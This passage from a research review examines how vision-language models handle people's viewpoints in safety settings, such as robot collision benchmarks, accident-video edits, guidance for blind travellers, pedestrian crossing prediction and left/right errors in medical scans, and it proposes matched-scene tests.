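A worker 30 metres away is 9.5 degrees below the horizontal. If the camera tilts by one degree without anyone noticing, the system may place the worker 3.6 metres too far away. The estimated position of a truck next to the worker shifts by about the same amount, so the distance between them stays roughly right. But if a barrier's position comes from a site plan, it doesn't shift, and the worker could appear to be on the wrong side of the barrier.

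Models that control robots directly are also sensitive to camera position. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that even a model built to handle moved cameras performed poorly once the camera shifted by more than 15 degrees.

Estimating depth from the picture avoids some of this setup but introduces other errors. *TrianguLang* (2026) used Depth-Anything-3, the depth program in Allocentric Perceiver, and found an error of about 5 centimetres, too small to matter for most warnings. But the program failed on mirrors and glass, which could be a problem when judging whether a driver behind a windscreen can see a pedestrian.

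Some repairs may be too slow for live warnings. Abstract Perspective Change took 17.5 seconds per question on two graphics cards, long enough for a truck at 10 kilometres per hour to travel almost 50 metres. Generating a full view of the scene took more than four minutes. *Qwen-3D* (2026), a model that works from a 3D reconstruction, takes roughly 3 to 7 seconds for the first answer about a scene and 2 seconds for later ones. Later answers reuse the reconstruction, which works for walls and parked machinery but not for a moving truck.

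The trained models don't need a separate 3D reconstruction for each question. However, LLaVA with embodiment tokens requires the person's shoulders and hips to be visible, and a barrier may hide them. AlloEgo-VLM gives two descriptions of where something is, so the warning system has to select the one in the worker's frame of reference.

### No test on a safety decision

None of these studies tested a repaired model on whether to warn a person or stop a machine. The robot running AlloEgo-VLM searched for objects in a simulated office and hospital, and a wrong answer put nobody in danger. The closest evidence comes from a hazard benchmark in which a top-down map reduced false alarms.

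Better answers about perspective may not lead to better warnings. A geometric repair might correct the invented Model C's answers about visibility but still leave it giving almost no warnings, or make it warn nearly everyone, as Model D did. In the Director Task, Claude Opus 4.7 still usually moved the wrong block when it was first asked about the director's view in a two-step prompt.

An experimenter could test a repair by measuring a model's awareness effect and both warning rates before and after the repair, on matched scenes that include side-on workers and barriers. The experimenter should run the test twice, once with perfect positions and facing directions and once with estimates from the site's cameras. The difference between the two results would show how much of the benefit is lost to measurement errors.

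## Benchmarks of hazard detection around people

Several benchmarks test whether models can recognise danger to people near robots, vehicles and machinery. Models make many errors on them, some of which look like failures to consider what a person can see. Many of the errors have other explanations, though, and none of the benchmarks described here is known to use the matched scenes that could confirm such a failure.

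### A robot and a person in one room

Wang and colleagues released TouchSafeBench in May 2026 and have since revised it. The benchmark tests whether models can tell from pictures that a robot has hit something or is about to. It contains 2,940 simulated indoor episodes with a person and a four-legged robot about a metre long. In half of them, the robot follows the person at a distance, and in the other half, both move objects around a shared space. The simulator films each episode from four positions, including the robot's arm and the person's head. It also logs every contact between the robot and the person, furniture or walls.

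There are two tasks, each with 450 clips of three frames. In the first, the model has to identify whether the robot is touching the person, something else or nothing. In the second, it has to predict whether the robot is about to hit the person, something else or nothing. Both tasks include near misses, in which the robot and the person are less than 1.5 metres apart but don't touch.

The main score is Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is how often the model is right when it gives that answer and R is the share of true cases it finds. A model that called every clip safe would have an F1 of 50 percent for "safe" and zero for the other two answers, so its Macro-F1 would be 17 percent. In GPT-5.5's best result on the first task, the F1 scores were 52.9 percent for safe clips, 43.1 for contact with objects and 72.6 for contact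 with the person, giving a Macro-F1 of 56.2.

The table gives percentages. The last column is the share of near misses in the second task that drew a warning of any collision:

| | Input | Current contact, Macro-F1 | Early warning, Macro-F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Arm and head cameras | 50.9 | 41.1 | 77.3 |
| | All four cameras | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74.0 |
| | Top-down map only | 37.3 | 50.7 | 34.0 |
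| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Arm and head cameras | 46.8 | 48.0 | 64.0 |
| | All four cameras | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70.0 |
| | Top-down map only | 39.2 | 49.9 | 28.0 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Arm and head cameras | 49.6 | 42.3 | 34.0 |
| | All four cameras | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34.0 |
| | Top-down map only | 24.2 | 39.6 | 6.0 |
| Human expert | Arm and head cameras | 58.3 | 59.9 | 46.9 |
| | All four cameras | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22.2 |

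GPT-5.5 had the best model score on either task, 56.2 percent. The expert, one person who labelled each clip once, reached 74.1 percent on the same task. The expert did much worse with only the arm and head cameras, so part of the models' difficulty is that those pictures don't show the robot's whole body. Better prompts are unlikely to close the gap, since Wang and colleagues tried three other versions of GPT-5.5's prompt and none raised its accuracy by more than 3.3 points.

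### Closeness mistaken for collision

GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate was 77.3 percent with pictures from the arm and head cameras and 34.0 percent with a top-down map instead. The map shows the floor plan, with the paths of the robot and the person drawn as lines with arrows.

The exact size of GPT-5.5's drop is doubtful. TouchSafeBench has 50 near misses in the second task, and a single run on 50 clips can't produce 77.3 percent. The figure does match 116 of the 150 clips with no collision risk, so it may include clips in which the person was further away. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 64 to 28 percent doesn't have this problem and is also large.

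Wang and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to what they call the proximity–collision fallacy. The model judges that the robot is hitting, or about to hit, a person who looks close, even if that person is walking away or standing outside the robot's path. The map probably helps because it shows directly whether the person's path meets the robot's.

The models raised fewer of these false alarms when they had less information about what the person could see: the map doesn't show where the person is looking, while the camera pictures include the view from the person's own head. So the false alarms may not come from ignoring that the person has seen the robot and will avoid it.

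Wang and colleagues traced some errors more directly, using real recordings of people walking near a wheeled robot. Motion capture gave the true distances, and the researchers asked GPT-5.5 whether the robot was within a metre of the person wearing the camera. It was right for 52 percent of 50 clips, which is about chance, and raised a false alarm for 10 of 12 near misses. Its answers agreed with its own distance estimates in 49 of the 50 clips, but those estimates correlated at only 0.24 with the true distances. GPT-5.5 was applying the one-metre rule correctly to the wrong distances, so a failure to take the person's perspective isn't needed to explain these errors.

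The models also overemphasized people when the robot was about to hit a wall or furniture. About half of their errors in these cases were warnings that it would hit the person instead.

### What a contact label leaves out

The correct answers in TouchSafeBench depend on whether the robot touches something. Suppose two clips show the same robot approaching along the same path, but the person is watching it in one and reading a phone in the other. If the robot hits both people or misses both, the correct answer is the same for both clips, so a model would get no credit for noticing the phone.

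A model could even lose marks for warnings that were right given what it could know at the time. In the earlier worked example, an unaware worker on a collision course escaped by luck one time in five. If a model warned 100 such workers, about 20 of the warnings would count as false alarms.

Contact labels could still indirectly reward a model for considering awareness if the people in the clips usually avoided a robot they had seen, because unaware people would be hit more often. But 73 percent of TouchSafeBench's episodes end with the robot touching the person, which suggests that the simulated people rarely get out of the way as an attentive person would. Even if they behaved realistically, a high score wouldn't show that a model had considered their awareness, because the model might just be good at judging paths.

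### Danger judged by distance or by onlookers

Other benchmarks use labels that are even further from the person's view. Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, sorted 1,243 pictures from a robot's camera into four danger levels based on the anthropologist Edward T. Hall's zones of personal space. A person very close to the robot therefore counts as in high danger. These labels suit a robot that follows a distance rule, but they don't distinguish a person who is watching the robot from one at the same distance with their back to it.

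Three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters did about as well as guessing overall. Before extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B found 40 percent of the high-danger pictures, while the other two found 2 to 3 percent. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training found 79 percent, but it also gave many false alarms and did poorly on the other danger levels.

Rudas and Kuzmenko also asked the models to draw a box around the person. The boxes overlapped the person's true position about as well when the model got the danger level wrong as when it got it right. A model can therefore get the danger level right without having located the person, in which case it is very unlikely to have worked out what they could see.

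*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) relies on people's opinions instead of measured distances or contacts. It contains 4,968 questions about 60 short recordings of remotely driven robots moving through crowds on a university campus. The questions cover where people are, how they move, and whether and how they interact with the robot. At least five people answered the questions about each scene, and a model's score is how often it agrees with them.

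The best model, o4-mini, agreed with a human answer 62 percent of the time. An average participant scored 60 percent, and always giving the most popular answer would have scored 74. A program with hand-written rules that used only the pedestrians' positions scored 64 percent. It also scored higher than every model on the questions about interactions, with 71 percent to o4-mini's 66.

These models are now old, but a high score on the questions still doesn't require perspective taking, because a program with no information about where anyone is looking can do well on them. The answers come from onlookers, who may misjudge what a pedestrian has noticed. The recordings show ordinary campus traffic, so nobody controlled what the pedestrians could see.

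### Erasing the road user

A stronger way to find out why a model warns is to change one thing in a scene and see whether the warning stops. *Same Clip, Different Moment*, released in November 2026, did this with real accident videos, most of them from dashboard cameras. An AI video editor made two altered versions of each of 207 clips. One version erased the road user involved in the accident, such as a motorcyclist, and filled in the background. The other only changed that road user's colour. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the road user from any effect of editing the video.

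Six models received the five seconds of video ending half a second before the accident and output whether to warn. Removing the road user eliminated 49 percent of the warnings GLM-5.3-Flash had given on the recoloured versions (81 of 164) and 77 percent of those GPT-6 Astra had given (132 of 172). The other four models fell in between.

Of 100 clips checked, the editor failed to remove the road user properly in 19, which still showed the road user or a replacement. In those clips, the edit had no clear effect on any model's warnings. In the other 81, removal reduced the share of clips with a warning by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the models' warnings depend on the hazard, though to very different degrees.

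In the 81 clips where the removal succeeded, Claude Opus 5.5 still warned on 25 and GLM-5.3-Flash on 31, while a person who hadn't seen the originals warned on only 6. In four of those six, the person was reacting to the camera car, which swerved to avoid something that was no longer there.

Some models warned earlier than people did, and others later. One second before the labelled start of the danger, people warned on 25 percent of the clips and Claude Opus 5.5 on 57 percent. Half a second before the accident, people warned on 84 percent, GPT-6 Astra on 69 percent and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL on 19 percent.

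Neither kind of error can be traced to perspective. Erasing a motorcyclist removes both the danger and the motorcyclist's view, so it can't show which of them affected the model's output. Dashboard footage is also poorly suited to the question because the camera has nearly the same view as the driver. A model that treats the two views as identical will usually be right unless the driver is looking away.

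The same editing method could test whether models account for a pedestrian's awareness of a hazard. The editor could turn the pedestrian's head towards an approaching car in one version and away from it in another, without changing the pedestrian's position or movement. A recoloured version would again serve as the control. As with the removals, someone would need to check that each edit had worked, which would be harder for a small head than for a missing car.

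### Pairs that differ in one cue

*EgoSafetyBench* (2026) comes closer to the matched-scene test than the other robot benchmarks. It has 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's viewpoint, with labels for every half second. Of these, 800 cover routine activity, scenes that only look suspicious, obvious hazards, and hazards that depend on context. They include nearly identical scenarios that differ only in one visible cue, which determines whether the scene is dangerous.

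The ten models tested usually recognised that a video contained a hazard but often missed the moments when it was present, especially if the hazard depended on context. Some models appeared safe because they raised alarms indiscriminately. The abstract doesn't specify whether the deciding cue is ever where a person is looking. If it is in some pairs, the difference in warning rates within those pairs would be an awareness effect.

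The other 400 scenarios pair misleading text, such as a sign or sticker that misrepresents the situation, with a truthful version. The misleading text made every model worse. The most vulnerable models missed up to a third of the hazards, while the more robust ones intervened too often when nothing was wrong.

A model that believes a false sign is making an error about the world, not about anyone's perspective. But the sign can also mislead people in the scene. Suppose a machine is running but has a sign that reads "switched off for repair". A good safety judge would recognise that the machine is dangerous and that a worker who has read the sign probably thinks it is safe, which makes a warning more urgent. A model that merely ignores false signs would recognise the danger but miss the worker's likely mistake.

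### Hazards that models see and still miss

A model can also make a safety error after seeing everything it needs to see. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues studied this in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), using SSU-Bench, released in October 2026. The benchmark contains 117 pairs of inputs. Each input combines a picture and a request that are harmless separately but may be dangerous together. In 57 pairs, one word of the request changes, as in "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" for a picture of a cliff edge. In the other 60, a small part of the picture changes. For example, a traffic light turns red.

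For each pair of pictures, the model judged whether the combination of picture and request was safe, and separately answered a question that tested whether it could see the changed detail, such as "Is the traffic light red?" Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters judged an unsafe picture safe in 78 cases. In 61 of those, they answered the question about the detail correctly.

Some of the 61 may have been lucky guesses, since guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. If we count only the cases where the model answered correctly about both pictures in the pair, which it can't do by always giving the same answer, 54 of 78 remain, still a clear majority. Two newer open models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, also recognised the changed detail in most of the unsafe pictures they judged safe.

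Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then examined the models' internal representations to find where information about the hazard was lost. In correctly judged pairs, this information moves from the changed part of the picture to the model's representation of the text that follows, and then to the last position, where the model produces its answer. When a model recognised a hazard but judged the scene safe, the first step was weak, and the text's representation changed only 9 to 20 percent as much as in correctly judged pairs. When the question was about the detail itself, the figure was 75 to 85 percent.

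To test this explanation, they strengthened the connection between the text and the parts of the picture that pushed the answer most towards "unsafe". This corrected the answers for 32 of 59 hazards that the models had recognised but not judged unsafe. Alternatives such as lowering the threshold for an "unsafe" answer corrected at most 18. This is fairly strong evidence that the failure occurs in that connection, at least in these models.

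A model could fail in this way without misjudging another person's perspective. In many of the pairs, the person asking is the one in danger, and the correct answer doesn't depend on what they have noticed. A more relevant pair includes a picture of a detergent pod on a child's saucer, which is dangerous partly because the child may not know what the pod is. But the other picture has something else on the saucer, so the two pictures differ in the hazard, not in what the child knows.

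Zhou found a related failure in the opposite direction, with models raising alarms although they had registered that the worker was far from the excavator. Zhou divides a model's hazard score, S, into parts:

S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 1 if the worker is near the excavator and 0 if they are far away, b is the average score for the far pictures, and Δ is the average increase when the worker is near. ε is the remaining variation between pictures.

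Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score was 0.68 with the worker far away (b) and rose by 0.62 (Δ) to 1.30 with the worker near. Both scores were above the alarm threshold of zero. For InternVL3.5-8B, the average score rose from 8.03 to 9.06, so far above the threshold that moving the worker made almost no practical difference. Qwen raised an alarm for 74 percent of the far pictures and InternVL for all of them.

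Both models still scored the near picture higher in most pairs, 79 percent for Qwen and 73 percent for InternVL. When Zhou removed the worker from the scenes, Qwen's alarm rate fell to 11 percent, which suggests that Qwen was reacting mainly to a worker and an excavator appearing together. InternVL raised an alarm even with no worker in the picture.

A simple classifier trained on Qwen's internal activations distinguished near from far better than Qwen's own answers did, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On unedited photographs, the classifier scored only 0.52. Qwen's activations may therefore encode a worker's distance less reliably on a real site than in Zhou's edited pictures.

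One of these models would probably raise an alarm if shown a worker calmly guiding a truck, but this would not necessarily mean that it had ignored the worker's view. The model may warn whenever a picture contains a person and a machine. In Zhou's results, Qwen raised an alarm 66 percent of the time even in the quarter of pictures with the most distant workers. A test of awareness therefore also needs scenes in which the worker is far from any danger, to identify models that warn indiscriminately.

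Driving tests show similar results. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) reports that models correctly answered 78 to 89 percent of questions about what was visible at junctions, but were much less consistent at using that information to make safe driving decisions.

This rival explanation doesn't fit every result, because GPT-5.5's errors on the real robot recordings came from misjudging distances, not from failing to use distances it had estimated correctly. The detailed evidence about what happens inside a model comes only from open models, which are generally weaker than the leading commercial ones. Still, the evidence is enough to show that a missed hazard or a false alarm near a person is not, by itself, evidence of a perspective error. SSU-Bench tests whether a model detects the hazard, but not whether it correctly identifies what the person in danger could see.

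### The missing comparison

None of these benchmarks reports a comparison in which only a person's line of sight or knowledge changes. They were not chosen through a systematic search for such a comparison, so one may exist elsewhere. *Same Clip, Different Moment* surveys 37 video safety and anomaly datasets, but it doesn't settle the question because its criteria didn't include what the people in the videos could see. The criteria were real footage, precise timing, enough video from before the danger, comparable safe footage, and a marked hazard that researchers were allowed to edit.

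TouchSafeBench could give a partial answer without new footage. It stores the position and direction of the camera on the person's head at every step, along with depth images. A researcher could use these to sort the clips by whether the robot was in the person's view as it approached, and then compare warning rates for clips with similar distances and speeds. The models would have to judge the clips without the head camera's footage, because that footage would make a robot in the person's view easier for the model to detect, and the comparison would mix the effect of the person seeing the robot with the effect of the model seeing it.

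One could also sort Zhou's pictures by whether the worker faces the excavator. Zhou pasted the same cut-out of a worker into both pictures of a pair, so the worker faces the same way in both. A worker who faces left is facing the excavator when standing to its right, and has their back to it when standing to its left. Comparing the models' hazard scores for near workers in these two groups would show whether the direction a worker faces affects the score.

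Neither comparison would control for other differences as well as a matched pair. A robot that approaches from behind may also be following a different kind of path, and workers on different sides of an excavator may be closer to its bucket or its tracks. A clear difference in warning rates would therefore need a follow-up with matched scenes. Finding no difference would be a first sign that the models do not use the direction people face, provided their warnings did vary with distance.

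## Studies of guidance, road and medical uses

Three practical uses of models depend on a person's view or on the left and right of their body. A blind pedestrian needs directions relative to where they are standing, in words they can act on without sight. Predicting whether a pedestrian will step into the road may depend on what they have seen. In a medical scan, "left" usually means the patient's left. Researchers have tested models on all three, but many of the wrong answers could have causes other than mistaking the person's perspective.

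### Advice a blind person can follow

A model that guides a blind person usually gets its pictures from a camera the person wears or holds. The camera's left and right then roughly match the person's, so the model can answer from the camera's point of view. It still has to account for the person being unable to see what the camera films.

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Task-Aware Predictor for Image-Text Alignment*, had 25 sighted people rate guidance of this kind. Three models with about 7 billion parameters each used photographs of streets and rooms to answer requests for help with tasks such as entering a particular shop. GPT-4o mini then refined the answers. Two or three people rated each answer for direction, distance, safety and four other qualities.

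An answer scored 5 out of 5 for safety if a blind person could safely do everything in it. It scored 4 if it included a common caution such as "watch out for cars", and 3 if its actions were safe but some were impossible for the user, such as watching, seeing or driving. Advice therefore scored lower if it didn't account for what the user could perceive. The raters saw one answer that included an instruction to look both ways before crossing.

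In the study by Kim and colleagues, raters considered most answers entirely safe and possible to follow, but directions and distances were often wrong.

A high safety score doesn't mean the directions were safe to follow. In one example, the first step was to turn left "in the 1 o'clock direction". In clock directions, 12 is straight ahead and each hour is 30 degrees, so 1 o'clock is to the right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answer scored 0.58 for direction and 0.83 for safety. The direction score also counts mistakes without weighting them by severity, so an answer with one wrong turn gets 4 out of 5 even if that turn leads into traffic.

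The raters were sighted and had to imagine which instructions would work for someone who can't see. Eight blind or low-vision people took part in pilot rounds but didn't rate these answers. The sighted raters could miss problems that a blind person would notice immediately, much as the pedestrians in the night-time experiments misjudged what drivers could see.

### Safety warnings and directions that go out of date

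In *PAVE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) used videos recorded by blind and low-vision people, with questions that such users had verified. They rewrote the reference answers to be accurate, short and usable without sight. After four reviewers had checked these answers against the videos, the researchers trained three models on them. An automatic evaluator scored the models' answers to 1,091 test questions, 245 of them about safety warnings.

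Twelve models without this training got between 17 and 47 percent of the safety questions right. InternVL2.5-8B did best after training:

| InternVL2.5-8B | Safety warnings | Navigation | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47% | 52% | 54% |
| Ordinary training on the rewritten answers | 69% | 57% | 63% |
| Full PAVE method | 75% | 65% | 67% |

Most of the gain on safety came from ordinary training. The rest of the method, which adapts the instructions to the type of question and rewards correct and helpful answers, added 14 correct answers out of 245. The best model still got a quarter of the safety questions wrong. The models were answering users' questions, so the results don't show whether a model would warn someone who hadn't asked.

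In the paper, every model tested gave the wrong direction to an exit after the camera had turned a long way. This looks like a reference-frame error over time. If the exit is straight ahead and the user turns 90 degrees to the right, the exit is then at 9 o'clock, but a model that relies on earlier camera frames would still direct the user straight ahead. It would be using the user's own frame of reference from a few seconds earlier.

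The overall score is a poor measure of how often this happens. When Li and colleagues shuffled the video frames, InternVL's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so few of its correct answers can have depended on the order of events.

Delay can cause the same error even when the model's answer is right for the picture it received. The three trained models took between 2.5 and 6.9 seconds per question. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 3 to 8 metres in that time, and may have turned a corner before hearing the model's directions.

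### The same route for a robot and a blind person

In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt real places from video as editable 3D scenes, added obstacles, and asked models to guide a humanoid robot, a blind or visually impaired person and a wheelchair user through the same scenes. A low barrier might be passable for the robot, risky for the blind person and impassable for the wheelchair user.

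Guidance for the blind person had to give distances in steps instead of metres and directions by the clock instead of left and right. It also had to explain the risk, avoid visual language and tell the person not to continue if the route was blocked. An answer passed only if it met all these requirements. On 1,931 test routes, the pass rates of seven open models ranged from 12 to 44 percent. On a sample of 200 routes, Gemini 3.6 passed 52 percent and GPT-4o passed 43 percent.

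The overall pass rate counts wrong directions and missing risks together, so it doesn't show that the models usually got the direction wrong. An answer with a perfect direction would still fail if it left out the risk. The prompts also included hints about the clock directions of the goal and the obstacle, which a model could often copy.

Hu and colleagues also had models classify each route as passable, passable with a detour, risky or blocked, both for a robot and for a blind person. Each model labelled between 2 and 38 percent of routes correctly for the robot but wrongly for the blind person. The reverse happened on at most 1 percent. The benchmark gives both travellers the height of an ordinary pedestrian, so many of the differences between their correct labels should come from what they can perceive.

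This is close to the matched-scene test because the picture stays the same while the traveler changes. But according to the paper's description, the robot's prompt also includes the accessibility label itself, while the blind person's includes only hints about risk and which side to pass on. That could explain why the models were right about the robot on at least 97 percent of routes, and why mistakes in the other direction were so rare. A fairer comparison would leave the labels and hints out of both prompts.

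### Predicting a crossing from the pedestrian's own video

The road study also uses video from the person's viewpoint, but the model predicts what the person will do instead of advising them. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from the virtual-reality experiments with pedestrians and automated shuttles mentioned earlier. The model receives two seconds of video and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross or yield in the next second. The researchers trained and tested the model on different participants.

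| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answering "yield" | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without training, the best of the untrained models | 63% |
| Specialist model trained for this task | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B after training | 78% |
| GroundVQA, a video question-answering model, after training | 79% |

Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step lowered its score to between 57 and 59 percent. In one case, the model made a mistake about the shuttle rather than about the pedestrian's view. Its reasoning described the shuttle as moving and already past, when it had stopped for the pedestrian.

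The headset also recorded where people looked. Describing the gaze direction in words lowered the untrained model's score from 63 to 59 percent, while marking the gaze on the video with a red dot raised the score to 64. Gaze helped more after training. The trained Qwen3-VL-2B did best when it received the pedestrian's gaze, position and speed. Li and colleagues report a 14.5 percent improvement over the specialist, or about 83 percent correct if they calculated the improvement as they did in their other comparisons.

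A good score doesn't require much understanding of the pedestrian's view. The researchers labelled a clip "cross" if the pedestrian moved faster than a set speed for most of the following second. Someone who is already walking quickly will often still be doing so a second later, so their current speed is a strong clue to the label. Adding gaze to position and speed did improve the score on the test set.

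### Receiving a view instead of working it out

The pedestrian's own video gives a model most of the pedestrian's perspective. It doesn't show objects that are behind the pedestrian or blocked from their view, and its left and right match theirs. A model using a roadside camera would have to work out all of this from the pedestrian's position and the direction they face. The eye tracker also supplied the gaze, which general models often misread from pictures of people. The 79 and 63 percent scores therefore don't show whether a model could infer a pedestrian's view from across the road. Even with the pedestrian's own video, a model has to judge what they have noticed, what they know and what they expect.

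In the building-site example, putting the camera on the worker's helmet would keep the model from wrongly assuming that the worker could see the truck. But a stack of pallets that hid the truck from the worker would also hide it from the camera, so the model wouldn't know about the truck either. To give a warning, the system would need a second camera that could see the truck and a way to connect the two views. Kim and colleagues faced a similar limit with guidance for blind people, and left out requests about places between 4 and 8 o'clock because these were behind the camera.

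### The patient's left in a medical image

Doctors usually view a scan as if facing the patient, so the patient's left side appears on the right of the picture. The liver, which is normally on the patient's right, appears on the left. The statement "The liver is to the right of the stomach" is therefore true from the patient's perspective but false as a description of the picture.

Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, tested whether models could identify the relative positions of organs. They took slices from abdominal CT scans, randomly rotated and flipped them, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the liver was to the right of the stomach. The correct answer depended on where the organs appeared in the image, and the prompt told the models not to rely on anatomy. GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro all got about half the questions right, no better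 than guessing.

GPT-4o's answers to the questions about left and right matched the picture 50.6 percent of the time and normal anatomy 75.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o may have been using the patient's left and right, as a doctor might, or it may have been recalling where organs usually are without using the picture.

The flipped scans help to separate these explanations. In a scan flipped from left to right, the liver appears on the right of the picture, so a model that applied the medical convention would place it on the patient's left. GPT-4o instead tended to answer that it was on the right, which matches both the picture and normal anatomy. On unflipped scans, where the picture and normal anatomy disagree, its answers matched the picture no more often than guesses would. Together, these results suggest that GPT-4o was recalling anatomy.

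When Wolf and colleagues put letters on the organs and asked only about the letters' positions, GPT-4o got more than 85 percent right, so telling left from right in a picture was not its main difficulty. A model that relies on normal anatomy could miss the patients whose organs are in unusual places.

### Boxes around the wrong side

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, asked newer models to draw a box around a named body part. In 56 requests, the name included a side, such as "Left Kidney". A box counted as a side-swap if its centre was in the opposite half of the picture from the centre of the correct box.

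| Model | Side-swaps out of 56 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 |

The measure compares two positions in the same picture, so it doesn't depend on the medical convention. It is a fair count of boxes on the wrong side, but weak evidence of why they are there. A model would make a side-swap if it took "Left Kidney" to mean the kidney on the left of the picture, or if it simply put the box in the wrong place.

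GPT-5.1 and GLM-4V-Plus swapped sides about three quarters of the time, well above the half expected by chance. Mistaking the picture's left for the patient's left could explain this, as could a tendency to draw boxes on one side when most of the correct boxes were on the other. Chen and colleagues didn't test the cause. A test could ask for the same kidney first as "the patient's left kidney" and then as "the kidney on the right of the picture". If the swaps occurred only with the first wording, a reference-frame error would be the likely cause.

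A model can also choose the correct side without locating the organ. GPT-5.5 never swapped sides, but across all 418 requests, only 18 percent of its boxes overlapped the correct one by at least half. Overlap here is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Showing a model only the relevant organ doesn't solve the problem either. When Chen and colleagues cropped scans to the correct region, four models' accuracy on short-answer questions fell by 0.9 to 18 percentage points. They suspect that cropping removes useful context, including clues about which side of the body is in view, but they didn't test this separately.

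### Tracing an accident to a person's view

All six studies scored answers to prepared tests, so they can't show whether a system in everyday use has hurt someone by misjudging their point of view. Human mistakes about location have caused harm. Wolf and colleagues cite operations on the wrong side of the body that followed radiologists' errors.

An investigator would need the original picture, the prompt and the model's exact answer to trace an accident to the model's use of the wrong frame of reference. They would also need to know where the person was and which way the person was facing when the answer arrived. If a blind pedestrian follows an instruction to step left and walks into a bicycle, for example, the model may have missed the bicycle or put it on the wrong side, or the pedestrian may have turned while waiting for the answer.

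The investigator could give the model the saved picture again and ask, in separate prompts, where the bicycle is in the picture and which side of the pedestrian it is on. If the model answers the first question correctly but uses the picture's left or right for the second when the pedestrian's is different, a reference-frame error is the likely explanation. With a camera on the pedestrian's chest, the two answers would normally be the same, so this test would be more useful for accidents filmed by a fixed camera. For the chest camera, the delay between the picture and the spoken instruction may matter more.
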